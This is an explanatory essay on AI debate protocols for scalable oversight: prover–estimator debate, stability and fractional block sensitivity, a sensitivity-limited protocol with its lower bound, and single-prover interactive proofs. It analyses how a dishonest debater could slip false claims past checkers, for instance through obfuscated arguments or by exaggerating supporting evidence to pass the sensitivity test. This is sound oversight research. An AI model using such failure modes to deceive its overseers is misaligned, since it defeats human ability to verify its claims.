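In doubly-efficient debate, honesty is a dominant strategy because Bob can run the program and name the first wrong line whatever Alice does. Prover–estimator debate gives only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob chooses his best reply to it. Rock–paper–scissors has the same structure, since the second player can beat any move the first player commits to, but no single move beats everything.

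The second theorem bounds Alice's error rate at this equilibrium. Suppose that provability and stability hold on nearly all questions, and that neither player can gain more than ε/ρ^(d+1) by changing strategy. Then her error rate is below 5ε, so if ε is 1%, she is right more than 95% of the time.

The proof compares Alice's current payoff with what she would earn by switching to complete honesty. If she switched, she would earn at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob. If she is currently wrong on a share γ of the questions, Bob's best reply limits her to at most (1 − γ + ε)/ρ^(d+1), and since he may be playing slightly below his best, she could earn up to ε/ρ^(d+1) more. In equilibrium, switching would gain her at most ε/ρ^(d+1), so γ is at most 5ε.

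Because Alice leads, developers should train the two debaters at different speeds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her current play. Otherwise, she could learn to exploit errors that he would soon have fixed. Li and colleagues consider this kind of training much less stable and tractable than training towards a dominant strategy. Guan and Hou (2026) report in *When Debate Fails* that two copies of a small language model trained this way did not settle into honest play.

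The theorem also needs the exceptions to be very rare, because the reward for honesty is small. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, an honest Alice earns 1/256 of a point on a question where she has a stable argument. If she wrongly believes that her argument is stable, she can lose up to 1.33 points across the four stakes. If that happened on more than about one question in 340, complete honesty could give her a negative average score. She can protect herself by saying "about right" whenever she doubts her argument, but only if she can tell which of her arguments are stable.

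## Stability and the arguments it excludes

Alice can work out how stable a step of her argument is by finding the least doubt Bob needs to overturn it. Bob can spread his doubt over many subclaims and choose whether they fail together or one at a time.

The definition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in July 2026 allows for all of this. Suppose Bob's probabilities make each subclaim come out wrong with a chance of at most ε, however the errors are correlated. The step is ρ-stable if the conclusion then comes out wrong with a chance of at most ρ times ε, whatever the value of ε. In symbols, let z be the true answers to the subclaims, z′ the answers drawn from Bob's probabilities, and M the rule that combines them:

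if P[z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ] ≤ ε for every subclaim i, then P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρ · ε.

The condition must hold at every claim the debate could reach, so one fragile step anywhere in Alice's tree breaks it. The smallest ρ that works equals fractional block sensitivity, an older measure of yes-or-no functions. Li and colleagues built their protocol on this measure.

### How much doubt overturns a conclusion

Suppose two-thirds of a large number of studies support a drug, and Alice claims that most studies support it. A study that Bob rejects counts against the drug. To overturn the claim, he must reject a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If he picks that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrongly rejected, but the conclusion is wrong every time. The error rate is four times higher for the conclusion than for the subclaims, so ρ is 4.

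If six of nine studies are favourable, Bob has to reject two of the six. Each of the six then has a one in three chance of rejection, so ρ is 3. For any majority vote, ρ is the number of favourable studies divided by the number Bob must reject.

Now suppose the conclusion needs all q steps to hold, as in a proof, and Bob rejects one step at random. Each step fails with a probability of only 1/q, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is q. No combination rule can have a larger ρ, because the conclusion can be wrong only if at least one subclaim is. If each of the q subclaims is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most qε.

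ρ is at least 1 for any claim that depends at all on its subclaims, because Bob can take any set of subclaims whose joint failure would overturn the claim and make them all fail together with probability ε.

The value of ρ also depends on the correct verdict. If one step in a chain of ten is false, the correct verdict is that the chain fails, and Bob can reverse this only by wrongly accepting the false step, so ρ is 1. A debater who knows where a long proof goes wrong therefore has a very robust argument against it, while a debater defending a correct proof of the same length has a fragile one.

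### Why long proofs gain nothing

The table compares the number of debates that training needs, ρ^d, with the number of steps in a full search, q^d. Both are for a tree with six levels in which every claim depends on nine subclaims in the same way.

| How each claim rests on its nine subclaims | ρ | Debates needed (ρ^6) | Claims at the bottom (9^6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, all nine favourable | 1.8 | 34 | 531,441 |
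| Majority vote, six favourable | 3 | 729 | 531,441 |
| Chain, all nine must hold | 9 | 531,441 | 531,441 |

Arguments that accumulate evidence do well by this measure, but a proof or program that a single wrong step would break does no better than exhaustive search.

Alice can't get around this by using smaller steps. Any argument that people could check line by line can be split into two claims, that its first half is correct and that its second half is. Both must hold, so ρ is only 2, which looks very stable. But a proof of a million lines takes about twenty such rounds. Although the theorem still covers the proof, an honest Alice would earn only 1/2^21, or about one two-millionth of a point. An argument saves work only if ρ is small compared with q.

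The provable savings are narrower when Bob's own work counts, because ρ then has to be below the square root of q. Six favourable studies out of nine fail this condition because ρ equals the square root of q. A two-thirds majority with ρ = 4 needs more than sixteen studies per step, which makes the factor 2^(3q) in Bob's size greater than 10^15. The theorem therefore guarantees a saving mainly when the studies in a small group are nearly unanimous.

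Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect many practical questions to have a small ρ, because empirical science and legal argument combine many uncertain pieces of evidence. They also defend the condition as reasonable in itself, because human judgements are imprecise and they think people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on the precise way many imprecise judgements fit together. Chen and colleagues defend a similar condition for their protocol, which requires the answer to stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers change.

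This is a good reason to distrust a fragile argument made of vague judgements, but not a proof whose steps are each beyond serious doubt. In a debate, doubt also comes from Bob, who gains points by raising it, so the amount he expresses may be unrelated to how reliable the steps are.

### The error in the first version

The June 2025 version defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined as co-authors, found and fixed the error.

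The difference is which probabilities have to be close to the truth. A conditional probability is the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers already drawn for earlier ones. A marginal probability is the chance that it is true averaged over all the ways the other answers could turn out. In the debate about N, the rising chances that Bob gave the ten intervals, from 1/10 to 100%, were conditional probabilities. The marginal probability of each interval was 1/10.

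The first definition covered only cases in which Bob's conditional probabilities stay within ε of the truth, whatever the earlier answers were. The corrected definition requires only his marginal probabilities to stay that close, so it covers many more ways for Bob to be wrong.

Suppose all ten steps of Alice's argument are true, and Bob rejects one of them at random. His error is 10% on each step by the marginal measure, but 100% on the last step by the conditional measure whenever he has accepted the first nine. The first definition therefore didn't count his errors as small and didn't limit their effect on the conclusion. But the rules allow Bob to play this way, and Alice can rarely exploit his 100% error because it arises in only one draw out of ten.

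The two definitions can lead to very different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose nine studies are all favourable, and Bob's probability for each can be wrong by at most 10%. If the limit applies to his conditional probabilities, he is no more likely to get five or more studies wrong than if his errors were independent, which keeps the chance below 0.1%. If it applies to his marginal probabilities, he can reject five studies at random 18% of the time and none otherwise. He still gets each study wrong only 10% of the time, but he gets the majority wrong 18% of the time, about 200 times as often as under the conditional limit.

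The first definition allowed errors to shrink on the way up the tree. Brown-Cohen and Irving explained in 2025 that if Bob believed each subclaim with 90% probability, he should believe the main claim with, say, 95%. The corrected definition can't guarantee that errors shrink, because ρ is never below 1.

The repair also meant dropping the first version's proof that a stable argument exists whenever the claims at the bottom of the tree have enough independent evidence behind them. The proof's method came from John von Neumann's work on building reliable circuits out of unreliable parts. Alice supports each claim with several pieces of evidence, takes a majority vote, and repeats this at every level.

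Voting no longer helps a chain. Suppose Alice has ten steps that must all hold, and she supports each with three pieces of evidence, of which two are enough. Bob picks one step at random and rejects two of its three pieces, also chosen at random. The conclusion then always fails, but each piece has only a 1/10 × 2/3 = 1/15 chance of being wrongly rejected. The extra evidence has raised ρ from 10 to 15 because Bob can spread his rejections over more pieces.

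Independence was hard to establish in any case. Brown-Cohen and Irving asked whether a judge who receives three pieces of evidence could tell if they were independent. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* describes how all the pieces could rest on one flawed assumption or source, so that they fail together or not at all. For example, if nine drug trials used the same faulty blood test, someone checking them one at a time would find the usual error rate in each and would not see that a vote among them offers no protection.

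### A true claim without a stable argument

Only an honest Alice needs stability, because it limits how far Bob can split a lie into small errors. The soundness half of the theorem does not require stability.

Suppose Alice has written a program with 1,000 functions and correctly claims that none of them sends users' data to outsiders. She can tell that each function is clean, but the only way she knows to argue for the claim is to divide the program into ten parts, each part into ten files, and each file into ten functions. Every piece has to be clean, so ρ is 10 for her argument. The developers have set ρ to 4 in the rules, and the debate has three rounds.

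Bob gives the claim a probability of 0%. He then gives each part a 10% chance of containing a leak, each file in the part Alice picks a 1% chance, and each function in the file she picks a 0.1% chance. His probabilities are consistent at every stage, so Alice earns nothing on average until the judge looks at one function and finds it clean, which earns her 0.001 points. An argument that met the condition would have guaranteed her at least 0.0039 points.

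Alice can do worse than this. The theorem's honest prover says "too low" about every true claim. Bob can agree with her until the last breakdown and then claim that the file he has just called clean contains a leak. She loses 0.25 points for that round. Because he has spread his doubt over ten functions, she wins back only 0.1 from the judge. If the argument had been stable with ρ = 4, she would have won back at least 0.25.

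Now suppose one of the 1,000 functions leaks data and neither debater can find it. Bob gives the same probabilities as before. Alice picks a clean function 999 times out of 1,000 and gains 0.001 points each time. Once in 1,000 she picks the leaking function and loses 0.999, so her average is zero. Her honest counterpart averages at most 0.001. It takes about a thousand debates to tell the two apart, as many as there are functions to check.

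An honest Alice needs only one stable argument, and training should push her towards it because the others earn her less reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a programmer would need to provide good test coverage, so that the tests together make a convincing case even if Bob doubts each one. This suits ordinary bugs, which usually show up in many tests. It helps little with a function that leaks data only on one particular secret input, because every test could miss that input.

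Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest a way to divide the work, though they present it only as an optimistic hope. Perhaps all the claims that matter either depend on every step being exactly right, as mathematical proofs do, or rest on noisy evidence, as most scientific knowledge does. The debaters could then give machine-checked Lean proofs of the exact subclaims and use prover–estimator debate for the rest.

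If the developers could define "sends users' data to outsiders" exactly, that would help with the program, though a person would still have to judge whether the formal definition matched what they meant. Such a definition wouldn't help with the claim that no part of the program misleads its users, which needs human judgement at every step and fails if any part misleads them. Long legal arguments can have the same problem when each step is a matter of interpretation and the conclusion needs all of them.

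### The argument over what the protocol solved

Barnes raised this problem when the protocol first appeared. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she also called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, "a bit misleading". She believed the title would change in the next version, but the July 2026 version still has it.

She saw two ways obfuscated arguments might not matter. They might be rare in practice, perhaps because an honest debater can usually find a compact and stable argument for what it knows. Or somebody might design the protocol she hoped for, which would recognise the arguments whose flaws the debaters could find. Prover–estimator debate doesn't distinguish those arguments from others, so its usefulness depends on stable arguments being common. Irving replied, "I agree with this!" The post explicitly leaves open whether most questions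 have stable arguments in practice.

Pfau thought Barnes might be underrating the result because she already understood the problem better than most. If she had always known that obfuscation need only threaten completeness, she would learn little from the protocol, but it should still change the minds of most people who knew about the problem. Barnes confirmed that she had always seen it that way. She said her original question was how to distinguish a certain class of honest arguments from dishonest obfuscated ones.

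Another reader asked for a claim that would be hard to support with a stable argument. Barnes pointed to any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that fail if any step is wrong. Her answer concerned the first definition, but the chain of q steps shows that it also holds under the corrected one. She added that stability trades off against compactness, and that what matters is how quickly exploring the tree reveals which debater is dishonest.

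Irving added provability to these requirements. Without it, he said, Alice could make any problem stable by re-encoding the argument as a much larger table of numbers, in which one error anywhere would change most of the entries. Almost any entry would then be evidence about the whole argument. But each entry would also depend on the entire argument, so Alice generally couldn't compute it. A useful argument therefore has to be robust, reasonably short and made of claims that Alice can answer.

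The example of the program with 1,000 functions supports Pfau on soundness. In the older recursive debate, an Alice whose program contained a leak that nobody could find would win 999 times out of 1,000, so training would reward her for the false claim. In prover–estimator debate she gains nothing on average. Barnes was right that a judge could already have avoided rewarding such claims by ignoring every suspicious argument. But Barnes and Christiano had found no reliable way to tell which arguments deserved suspicion, so that judge would also have had to ignore many long arguments that were robust. The new rules reward an honest Alice for a robust argument without anyone having to certify in advance that it is robust.

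The example supports Barnes on completeness. When the program is clean, its author earns no more than she would if the judge checked functions at random. This holds even if Bob can recognise a leak on sight and knows there are none, because he still does better by pretending to be unsure. Under recursive debate, Bob would go straight to a leak if there was one, and Alice would win every time if there wasn't. The new protocol does worse than the one it replaced on the arguments Barnes most wanted to rescue, which are long and fragile but made of steps the debaters understand.

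Pfau thought it a priority to find out how often stable arguments exist. He suggested starting with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, but said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like there. Claims that something contains no flaw are an obvious case where stable arguments may not exist, and developers often need to check such claims about code, contracts or laws. The opposite claim, that there is a flaw in a particular place, has a ρ of 1, so a debater who knows of such a flaw can always make a stable case for it.

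## A protocol that rejects overly sensitive arguments, and its proven limit

In prover–estimator debate, Bob has to put a probability on every subclaim, and the proof that he can do this well relies on true answers that nobody has. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that requires much less of Bob, because he never has to judge whether a subclaim is true. Instead, he works out whether Alice's conclusion would still hold if a few of her subclaims were wrong. If not, she loses; otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues there.

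Li, Xun and Chen, who had found the error in the prover–estimator theorem, designed the new protocol with Brown-Cohen.

### The rules

The developers fix the number of rounds d, a limit ρ on sensitivity, and the rule for combining answers. The rule has to be simple enough for people to confirm that the subclaims, if answered correctly, would settle the claim. A debater who proposes a breakdown that fails this test loses. The debate then goes as follows:

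1. Alice answers the question.
2. She breaks her current claim into q subclaims and answers yes or no to each. If her answers don't combine to the claim she is defending, she loses immediately.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result is above ρ, she loses immediately.
4. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. The debate returns to step 2, with Alice defending her answer to that subclaim.
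5. After d rounds, the judge answers the one remaining question. Alice wins if her answer matches.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with an AI agent that has written a research paper in quantitative social science. Alice defends the paper's claim that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept the claim if most published papers in the field are sound and support it. Each subclaim is that one of those published papers is sound and supports the claim.

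Suppose there are 99 such papers, and Alice says that 66 support the assumption. If most of the 99 don't support it, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Even if Bob has read none of the papers, he can pick one of her claims at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, about 26%, of picking a false one.

If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one false answer could overturn her conclusion, and Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. With ρ set to 4, this argument fails the test in step 3. To pass, she has to say that at least 66 papers support the assumption. If she is lying, she therefore has to tell many lies, and Bob is more likely to find one by chance.

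### Measuring sensitivity

Bob's calculation uses fractional block sensitivity, which comes from the study of how much of its input an algorithm has to read. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) traces the definition to Tal (2013) and Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2016).

Take any set of subclaims and reverse all of Alice's answers to them. If the conclusion changes, the set is a sensitive block. When Alice counts 66 papers of 99 in her favour, any 17 of those 66 form a sensitive block, and so does any larger group of them. Now give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more, so that the blocks containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible:

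maximise Σ w_B over all sensitive blocks B, subject to Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks containing i, for every subclaim i.

This is a linear program, which means that both the quantity to maximise and the limits on it are simple weighted sums. Every linear program has a partner, its dual, and when a best solution exists, both have the same best value. Here the dual puts weights t_i on the subclaims instead of the blocks:

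minimise Σ t_i over all subclaims i, subject to Σ t_i ≥ 1 over the subclaims in B, for every sensitive block B.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) calls the first program packing and the second hitting. The packing program fits in as many blocks as possible without overloading any subclaim. The hitting program puts as little total weight as possible on the subclaims while still giving every block a full unit.

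Bob solves the second program. If the total weight is at most ρ, he divides each weight t_i by the total to get his probabilities. For the 66 papers, each weight is 1/17, so the total is 66/17, or about 3.9, and he picks each paper with probability 1/66.

The probabilities are less obvious when the subclaims play different roles. Suppose a claim holds if a blood sample was labelled correctly and at least two of three tests on it came back positive. Alice says yes to all four subclaims. The smallest sensitive blocks are the label alone and any two of the tests. The best weights are 1 for the label and 1/2 for each test, which add up to 2.5, so Bob picks the label 40% of the time and each test 20% of the time. He then has a 40% chance of catching an error if either the label or two of the tests are wrong. If he picked all four subclaims equally often, he would catch a wrong label only 25% of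 the time.

The first program also shows why this protocol covers the same arguments as prover–estimator debate. Suppose Bob, as estimator, picks a block with probability proportional to its weight and rejects every subclaim in it. The conclusion then always fails, but he rejects each subclaim with probability at most 1/ρ, where ρ is the total weight. This is the lowest bound that still lets him always overturn Alice's conclusion, and the definition of stability limits this same quantity. The second program gives the best way to search for an error when its location is unknown. Because the two programs have the same value, errors are hard to find in an argument that Bob can overturn while rejecting each subclaim only rarely.

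Bob can support an objection in step 3 by listing at most q blocks and their weights, because some best solution of the first program needs no more than that. Anyone can then confirm that the total exceeds ρ. Solving the programs may be harder than checking the list because the number of sensitive blocks can be close to 2^q, although there is a formula for simple rules such as majority votes.

### Why Bob doesn't need to know where the lie is

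Suppose Alice is defending a false claim in some round, and her breakdown passes both tests.

Her answers combine to the false claim, while the true answers would combine to its opposite, so at least one of her answers is wrong. If B is the set of her wrong answers, reversing only those makes all her answers true. This changes the conclusion, so B is a sensitive block.

Bob's weights sum to at least 1 on every sensitive block, including B. The total weight across all subclaims is at most ρ, because otherwise Alice would have lost, so his chance of picking a subclaim in B is at least 1/ρ.

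If he does, Alice begins the next round defending a false answer, and the same argument applies. Whatever she does, the chance that over d rounds she either fails a test or ends up with a false answer in front of the judge is at least 1/ρ^d.

Bob never finds out what B is, but the weights still work because they cover every sensitive block at once, including the one made of Alice's lies. In the 2018 protocol, Bob had to identify the false subclaim himself, and obfuscated arguments made that infeasible. Li and colleagues write that in their protocol he only has to understand the structure of the argument well enough to sample from it.

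An honest Alice's argument still has to meet the provability and stability conditions. If it does, she wins every time, whatever Bob does.

### The price of certainty

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, an Alice who gives a false answer has at least a 1 in 64 chance of losing each debate, so a single win is weak evidence that her answer is true. In this model the judge makes no mistakes and an honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so one loss is enough to reject an answer. Running 293 debates on the same question gives at least a 99% chance of catching a false answer. The full tree has 99 × 99 × 99 = 970,299 claims at the bottom, over 3,000 times the number of debates.

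The debaters save less work than the judge does. Alice must answer 99 subclaims in each of three rounds, or about 87,000 answers over 293 debates, slightly fewer if she reuses some.

These numbers depend heavily on sensitivity. The table assumes three rounds, 99 papers per step, and a limit ρ equal to the argument's sensitivity.

| Papers Alice counts in favour | ρ | Chance of exposing a false answer in one debate | Debates for 99% detection |
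|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1.98 | at least 1 in 8 | 34 |
| 66 | 3.9 | at least 1 in 59 | 268 |
| 55 | 9.2 | at least 1 in 771 | 3,545 |
| 50 | 50 | at least 1 in 125,000 | about 576,000 |

In the last case, the claim rests on 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 claims at the bottom, and checking each of them once would take less work than sampling.

Both theorems apply to the 66-paper case, but the earlier one, for prover–estimator debate, gives no usable saving there. Its proof uses a Bob whose compute grows with 2^(3q), which is more than 10^89 for 99 subclaims. The new protocol's sampling Bob avoids this growth, and the number of debates is smaller than the number of claims at the bottom whenever ρ is clearly below q.

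The saving is still only polynomial. With 99 subclaims per step and ρ = 4, the number of debates grows roughly as the 0.3 power of the size of the tree, so the protocol cannot handle arguments whose full trees are exponentially large.

### A guarantee for every question

Prover–estimator debate limits how much Alice can gain from lying on average over many questions, but not necessarily on any one question. Repeating the debate about N = 136,117,223,861 therefore might not have exposed her false claim that N was prime.

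In the new protocol, Alice has to claim that all ten intervals are free of divisors. One wrong answer would overturn that claim, so ρ is 10, which is over the limit of 4, and she loses at once. Bob doesn't need to look for the divisor. If Alice finds some other argument that passes the test, she still loses at least one in 64 debates about N itself.

The developers can use this to set scores that make lying a bad choice for Alice on each question separately. If she gains one point for a win and loses 100 for a loss, a false answer earns her at most (63 − 100)/64, or about −0.58 points on average. A true answer with a stable argument always earns her one point.

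Li and colleagues also claim that honest play is a dominant strategy for both debaters, whereas the earlier protocol had only a Stackelberg equilibrium. For Alice this is clearly right when she has a stable argument, because she then wins every time. For Bob it is right when the debate is repeated often enough that sampling almost certainly defeats any false answer. In a single debate, a Bob who can see which subclaim is false does better by choosing it than by sampling. The developers can let him do so, because the guarantee for an honest Alice holds whatever Bob does. A trained Bob might therefore catch many lies far more often than once in 64 debates.

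Bob's minimum duties are so light that he hardly needs to be an AI system. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, use a general version of this observation in a proof about privacy. A verifier can run the honest opponent itself, which turns any debate into a conversation with a single prover. In doubly-efficient debate, the verifier would then have to repeat the whole computation, because the honest opponent does. In the new protocol, the verifier would have to solve a linear program and draw a random number in each round.

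### When honesty loses

A true claim with a fragile argument does worse under this protocol than in prover–estimator debate. There, the programmer with the clean 1,000-function program, whose argument had a ρ of 10, earned a small amount. Here, with a limit of 4, she loses outright. If the developers raised the limit to 10, she would always win, but an Alice whose program contained a leak that nobody could find would lose only about one debate in 1,000. It would then take about 4,600 debates to be 99% sure of catching her, which is more work than reading all 1,000 functions.

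The test can also reward Alice for exaggerating the evidence for a true claim. Suppose that 55 of the 99 papers support her claim. The claim is true, but if she reports the papers honestly, ρ is 9.2 and she loses. If she says that 66 papers support it, she passes the test. Only 11 of those 66 answers are false, so Bob has a one in six chance of picking one.

If Alice had denied the claim instead, she would have had to say that at least 66 papers fail to support it, when only 44 do. Bob would then have a one in three chance of picking a false answer. Alice still does better here by arguing for the true conclusion, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Li and colleagues write that on each individual question "honesty is the best policy", but this holds for Alice only on questions where she has a stable argument.

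She might avoid the problem by finding a better argument, for instance by dropping weak papers from the list if the agreed rule allows it. Training would push her towards such arguments, but also towards exaggeration wherever exaggerating is easier.

### Why asking more cleverly doesn't help

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better on such arguments if it can access human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. The limit holds even for a single checker that combines the judge and an honest Bob, sees Alice's whole tree, can question her without limit, and can choose each question about human judgement based on earlier answers. The only restriction is that the checker can ask the human-judgement oracle at most m questions.

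Suppose people's answers make the claim at the top true, and every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ. The theorem states that there is another possible set of human answers that makes the claim false, yet changes the checker's chance of accepting it by at most m/ρ^d. A checker who is wrong with probability at most ε in both cases therefore needs

m ≥ (1 − 2ε) · ρ^d questions.

For ρ = 4, three rounds and an error of 1%, the lower bound is 63 questions to the judge. The protocol asks 293, one in each of its debates, so it is within a factor of five of the best possible.

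In the proof, an opponent changes some of the human answers in places where the checker rarely looks. The checker's probabilities of checking each claim at the bottom of the tree add up to at most m. Suppose we pick a sensitive block of bottom claims at random, in proportion to its weight in the first linear program for the whole tree. If the tree's sensitivity is R, each bottom claim falls in the chosen block with probability at most 1/R. The checker's probabilities inside the block therefore add up to at most m/R on average, so in at least one block they add up to at most m/R.

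The opponent reverses the human answers in that block, which makes the top claim false. Alice plays exactly as she would if the claim were true. Until the checker queries a claim in the block, it receives the same information whether the top claim is true or false, so it can't respond differently.

That R is at least ρ^d follows from nesting blocks inside one another. In a tree with 66 favourable papers out of 99 at every step, overturning the top claim takes 17 false subclaims, and overturning each of those takes 17 more. Over three levels, the opponent has to change 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 of the 66 × 66 × 66 = 287,496 answers that support the claim, or 1.7%. A checker who looks at one of the supporting answers at random misses the change more than 98% of the time. Complexity theorists already knew that sensitivity multiplies in this way. Li and colleagues adapted the result to a debate in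 which the checker can see the tree and talk to Alice.

The proof requires each claim at the bottom of the tree to correspond to a different oracle query. If ten subclaims all corresponded to the same query, one answer would settle them. The bound also applies to a particular tree, and Alice may have another argument for the same claim with a lower ρ.

The bound limits the work of Bob and the judge together, so it doesn't contradict the much smaller figures for the judge alone. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, a judge needs to look at only about log n bits, but an all-powerful Bob has already found the error. Doubly-efficient debate can reduce the judge's questions on these trees to one, but Li and colleagues point out that the debaters then have to work through all q^d claims. Bob's predictions of what a person would say also count as questions in the model.

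The protocol could therefore need far fewer than ρ^d human judgements per question. If Bob can predict the judge, he can rehearse the debate against copies of Alice until he finds a line of argument that ends in a false answer, and then bring only that line to a person. This works if Alice answers in the real debate as her copies did. Li and colleagues accordingly say that allowing more sensitive arguments takes more computing time when the models run.

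The proof's strongest assumption is that human answers come from a black box, so the opponent can change any of them as if the questions were unrelated. Real debaters know a great deal about which answers are plausible. For example, a Bob who understands programming may notice from a program's overall design that it could leak data only through its network module, which leaves him few functions to check. The theorem doesn't cover such knowledge, so it leaves open whether debate could handle long, fragile arguments whose steps the debaters understand well.

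### Two ways past the limit

Li and colleagues suggest two directions for going further. The first is to use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, since the protocol never requires him to solve any. They write that he might be able to exploit limits on Alice's computing power. The lower bound assumes no such limits, so a protocol that exploited them could in principle beat it. They say only that "one might hope" for this and describe no mechanism. The 2024 attempt to let Bob test Alice with secretly solved puzzles went in this direction.

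The second is to open the black box of human judgement. Complexity theorists have known for decades that a single prover can convince a weak verifier of any true claim in PSPACE, provided the computation is an explicit formula. The proof turns the formula into arithmetic, so that "x and y" becomes x times y, and then tests it with numbers such as 5 and 7 in place of yes and no, which exposes errors very efficiently. A person can say whether a study is flawed, but can't give consistent answers about a study whose flaw has the value 5. Li and colleagues think it "seems implausible" that these methods will carry over, because someone would have to read the code behind human judgement. They think a milder departure from the black box might help.

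Some proposals of the milder kind already exist. Chen and colleagues have a protocol for oracles with a particular algebraic structure, which might suit a database better than a person. Chiesa and colleagues propose that the oracle attach a digital signature to each answer, so that anyone can confirm the answer is genuine without asking again. Alice collects the signed answers to every question her argument depends on, and gives a short cryptographic proof that she has them and that they lead to her conclusion. The verifier never queries the oracle, so the argument's sensitivity doesn't matter.

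This replaces trust in an honest opponent with trust in whoever signs the answers. Signing takes little work when the oracle is a database, but a human oracle still has to judge every step once. The program with 1,000 functions needs 1,000 signed judgements, which is the labour that debate was meant to save.

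## Whether a second debater is still needed

In the sensitivity-based protocol, Bob only has to do a calculation and make a random draw, which an ordinary program could do. Chen and colleagues had already asked in July 2026 whether a verifier could do without a second debater. Debate needs two systems of equal ability with the right incentives, and at least one of them has to be truthful. Chen's group worried most about the truthfulness requirement, because it rests on the 2018 hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

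### Convincing a checker who can't see the answer

An interactive proof is a conversation between a powerful but untrusted prover and a weak verifier that can make random choices. For example, Alice tells a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, but they look identical to him. He hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. She is always right if the colours differ, but if she is lying she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

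Debate relies on an honest opponent for soundness, while Chen and colleagues' protocols rely on the verifier's random choices. The aim is for the honest prover to need only polynomial time and the verifier much less, and for the verifier to ask people far fewer questions than the computation itself requires.

Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol can cover every computation that consults an oracle. If the result depends on every one of many unpredictable oracle answers, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore look for protocols in two special cases.

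### When a few wrong answers don't matter

A computation is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result. Changing an early answer may change which questions are asked later. The new questions are answered truthfully, except that someone may change a few of those answers too, and so on. Only the deliberate changes count towards ε.

Suppose a research program puts 100,000 questions to people and is 1% robust. The simplest protocol works as follows:

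1. Alice runs the program and records every question and answer.
2. She sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the record, which she computes with a cryptographic hash function. She can later reveal any single entry and prove that it belongs to the record, but she can't change one without being caught.
3. She gives a short cryptographic proof, using a method that Joe Kilian published in 1992, that she knows a record with this fingerprint and that the program ends in yes when it receives the recorded answers.
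4. The verifier picks 200 entries at random, Alice reveals them, and the verifier puts those 200 questions to people. It accepts only if every answer matches.

If the true result is no, a record that ends in yes must contain more than 1,000 wrong answers. Each random pick then has more than a 1% chance of finding one, so the chance that all 200 picks miss is at most 13%. With 459 picks, that chance falls to at most 1%. A program with 100 million questions would need no more picks than this one.

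Alice must write her record before she learns which entries the verifier will check. Otherwise, she could tell the truth in those entries and lie in the rest.

This protocol is secure only against an Alice who lacks the computing power to break the hash function. Chen and colleagues also give versions that hold against unlimited computing power. In these, the verifier's own computing time grows roughly as

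εℓD + 1/ε + n,

where ℓ is the number of questions to people, D is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations and n is the length of the original question. If the questions form d levels, each depending on the answers below it, the whole sum grows by a factor of d. Part of the first term pays for checksums. Without a hash function, Alice could keep several slightly wrong records of the early answers in reserve and use whichever suited her later. She therefore has to send a checksum for each level at the start, and it has to be long enough that no two records close to the correct one share it.

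A computer can do this extra work. The number of questions to people still grows only as 1/ε, or d/ε with d levels.

Chen and colleagues defend robustness on much the same grounds as stability. They also suggest that developers could make many tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Majority votes protect against scattered mistakes, but taking them on each step of a proof doesn't make it more robust or more stable, because Alice can put all her false answers in one step. Redundancy helps when it adds separate routes to the conclusion, as in a literature review whose result holds by a wide margin. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn the idea into a theorem.

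The protocol also tolerates fewer honest mistakes than the word "robust" suggests, because the verifier rejects after a single mismatch in step 4. An honest Alice who mispredicts one human answer in 1,000 would fail about 18% of the time with 200 picks. The verifier could tolerate a few mismatches and check more entries, but the theorem doesn't cover that version.

### When the oracle follows a formula

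In the second case, the computation can be of any kind, even one as fragile as a long proof, but the oracle's answers must follow a polynomial of low degree, meaning a formula built from additions and a limited number of multiplications. This condition is useful because two different polynomials of degree k can agree at no more than k points.

Alice encodes all her questions in one polynomial, G, so that G(1) is the first question, G(2) the second, and so on. A second polynomial, F, encodes the answers in the same way. She commits to both and proves that the computation accepts with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random point u from an enormous range of numbers, and Alice reveals G(u) and F(u). The verifier asks the oracle a single question, G(u), and checks that the answer is F(u).

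If Alice has falsified even one answer, F differs from the polynomial she should have used, so the two agree at very few of the possible points. With a million operations, an oracle of degree 100 and a range of 2^128 numbers, her chance of going undetected is less than one in 10^30.

The question G(u) usually isn't one anybody would ask, because it is a point between real questions that the formula happens to give a value. A standard method extends any database to such points, but answering then requires a weighted sum over the whole database. People can't answer such questions, so only the robust case could plausibly describe human judgement. Chen and colleagues see the polynomial protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

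### How robustness compares with stability

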